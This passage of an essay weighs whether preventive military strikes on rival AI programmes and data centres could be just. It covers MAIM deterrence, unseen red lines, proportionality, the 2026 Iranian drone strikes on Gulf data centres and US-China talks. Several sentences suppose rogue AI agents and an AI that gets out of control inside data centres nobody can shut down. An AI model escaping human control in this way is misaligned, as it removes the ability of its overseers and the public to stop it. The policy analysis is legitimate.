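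Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the treaty might fail. Its members might suspect a secret project and have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. If they built one, they would lose the moral advantage over outsiders that their restraint had given them.

### Red lines that nobody can see

An AI programme may become dangerous without any outward sign, whereas a reactor or a centrifuge plant is recognisable even when its owner's intentions are unclear. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one. Rendall and colleagues note that governments cannot easily count AI as they count missiles, and existing tests of what it can do are imprecise.

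Under MAIM, a state should expect sabotage "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". There might therefore be as many red lines as there are rivals, and a programme could cross one without its managers knowing that it existed. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladders clear. A rival would then know what would happen to it at each stage, but it would also need to know which acts would start the escalation. Full automation of AI research might be the best candidate for such a trigger, but it has no sharp beginning. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing its early stages in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies.

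Governments may also misjudge who is behind an event. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the American president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. If a state lost control of its AI, the result could look like an attack by that state, when it might be the one most in need of help.

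A strike on an AI programme would pose the same timing problem as the strike on Osirak. It is most likely to succeed early, when there is little evidence that the programme is dangerous and a just cause is therefore hardest to prove. By the time the evidence is good, developers may have copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, to computers in several other places. Destroying a data centre can interrupt a training run, but it can't delete those copies. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence would be before it became one.

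### Nuclear-armed targets

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see some sign of it. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would make such a crisis worse.

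A missile strike on either country would almost certainly fail Brunstetter and Braun's condition that escalation be unlikely. One could reply, as they did about Iran, that a great enough danger justifies the risk of war. Yudkowsky's argument has this form, and if extinction is otherwise close to certain, it is hard to answer on proportionality alone. Reducing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation. Proportionality would then permit almost any raid, including one on the country that made the calculation. When the feared harm is everyone's death, proportionality does little to restrain a government, so the restraint has to come from the other conditions, above all from asking whether the attacker knows enough to say that its strike would reduce the risk.

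China's reaction to the CNAS report suggests how the target of a strike would see it. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It warned that governments could call any country's supercomputers, power grids or chip plants a "strategic threat". State media have an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning about labels applies equally to China and its rivals.

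### Whose computers they are

Most data centres serve many customers. The Iranian drone attacks of March 2026 give some idea of how a strike would affect those customers. According to The Intercept (2026), they were the first deliberate military attacks on private data centres. They hit Amazon buildings in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that provided computing services to customers throughout the Middle East. The impacts and fires damaged the buildings and cut off power to the equipment. Iran was already at war, so the attacks don't help us judge when prevention is just.

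Georgia Tech reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the data centres supported its enemy's military and intelligence activities. Just Security, a website on law and security, knew of no public reports on whether the United States had used data centres in the Gulf. American rules normally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on the Defense Department's own premises. But TechRadar writes that the attacks knocked American military systems offline. The disagreement shows that outsiders may know little about what a particular data centre does, even after it has been attacked.

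A government planning a preventive strike would have to count the harm to people who rented space on the same machines. Suppose that a fifth of a building trains the feared model and the rest runs hospital records and payments for several million people. Nobody at the hospitals is liable for anything, and some patients may die because a doctor can't see their notes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres far from cities, which would protect people living nearby but not the customers. They also want inspections that separate dangerous projects from everyday services. If the most dangerous training took place in buildings that did nothing else, a strike would harm fewer bystanders, which would also make it more tempting.

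### Whether a state could wait

Resilience is one alternative to force. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that the country could live through a rival reaching AGI without panic. They borrow the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable. Their proposal is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed. Mueller was one of MAIM's critics at RAND.

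Which advice is better depends on the danger. A country that can withstand its rival's success doesn't need to attack to prevent a bid for power, so resilience weakens the case for force where that case was already weak. Resilience helps less against a loss of control, and data centres that no enemy can shut down may also be impossible for anyone to shut down if the AI inside them gets out of control.

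Spying and theft are further alternatives. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stealing a rival's model would be a hostile act, but it would reduce the rival's advantage without destroying anything. It would increase the risk of a loss of control, however, by putting the same dangerous system in a second country.

The most important alternative to force is an agreement between the two leading states. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An alternative need not be certain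 to work for a strike to fail the necessity requirement, so talks count even though they might fail or a state might use them to gain time. A government that bombed a data centre in October 2026, with a meeting a few weeks away and no sign that a rival was about to lose control of an AI system, could not claim to have run out of other means.

The dialogue could also change what counts as a wrong. If the two governments agreed not to let AI design its successors without human supervision, and agreed how each could check on the other, a secret breach would break a rule both had accepted. The other side would then have a complaint that it would not have on the basis of a large lead or a frightening forecast alone.
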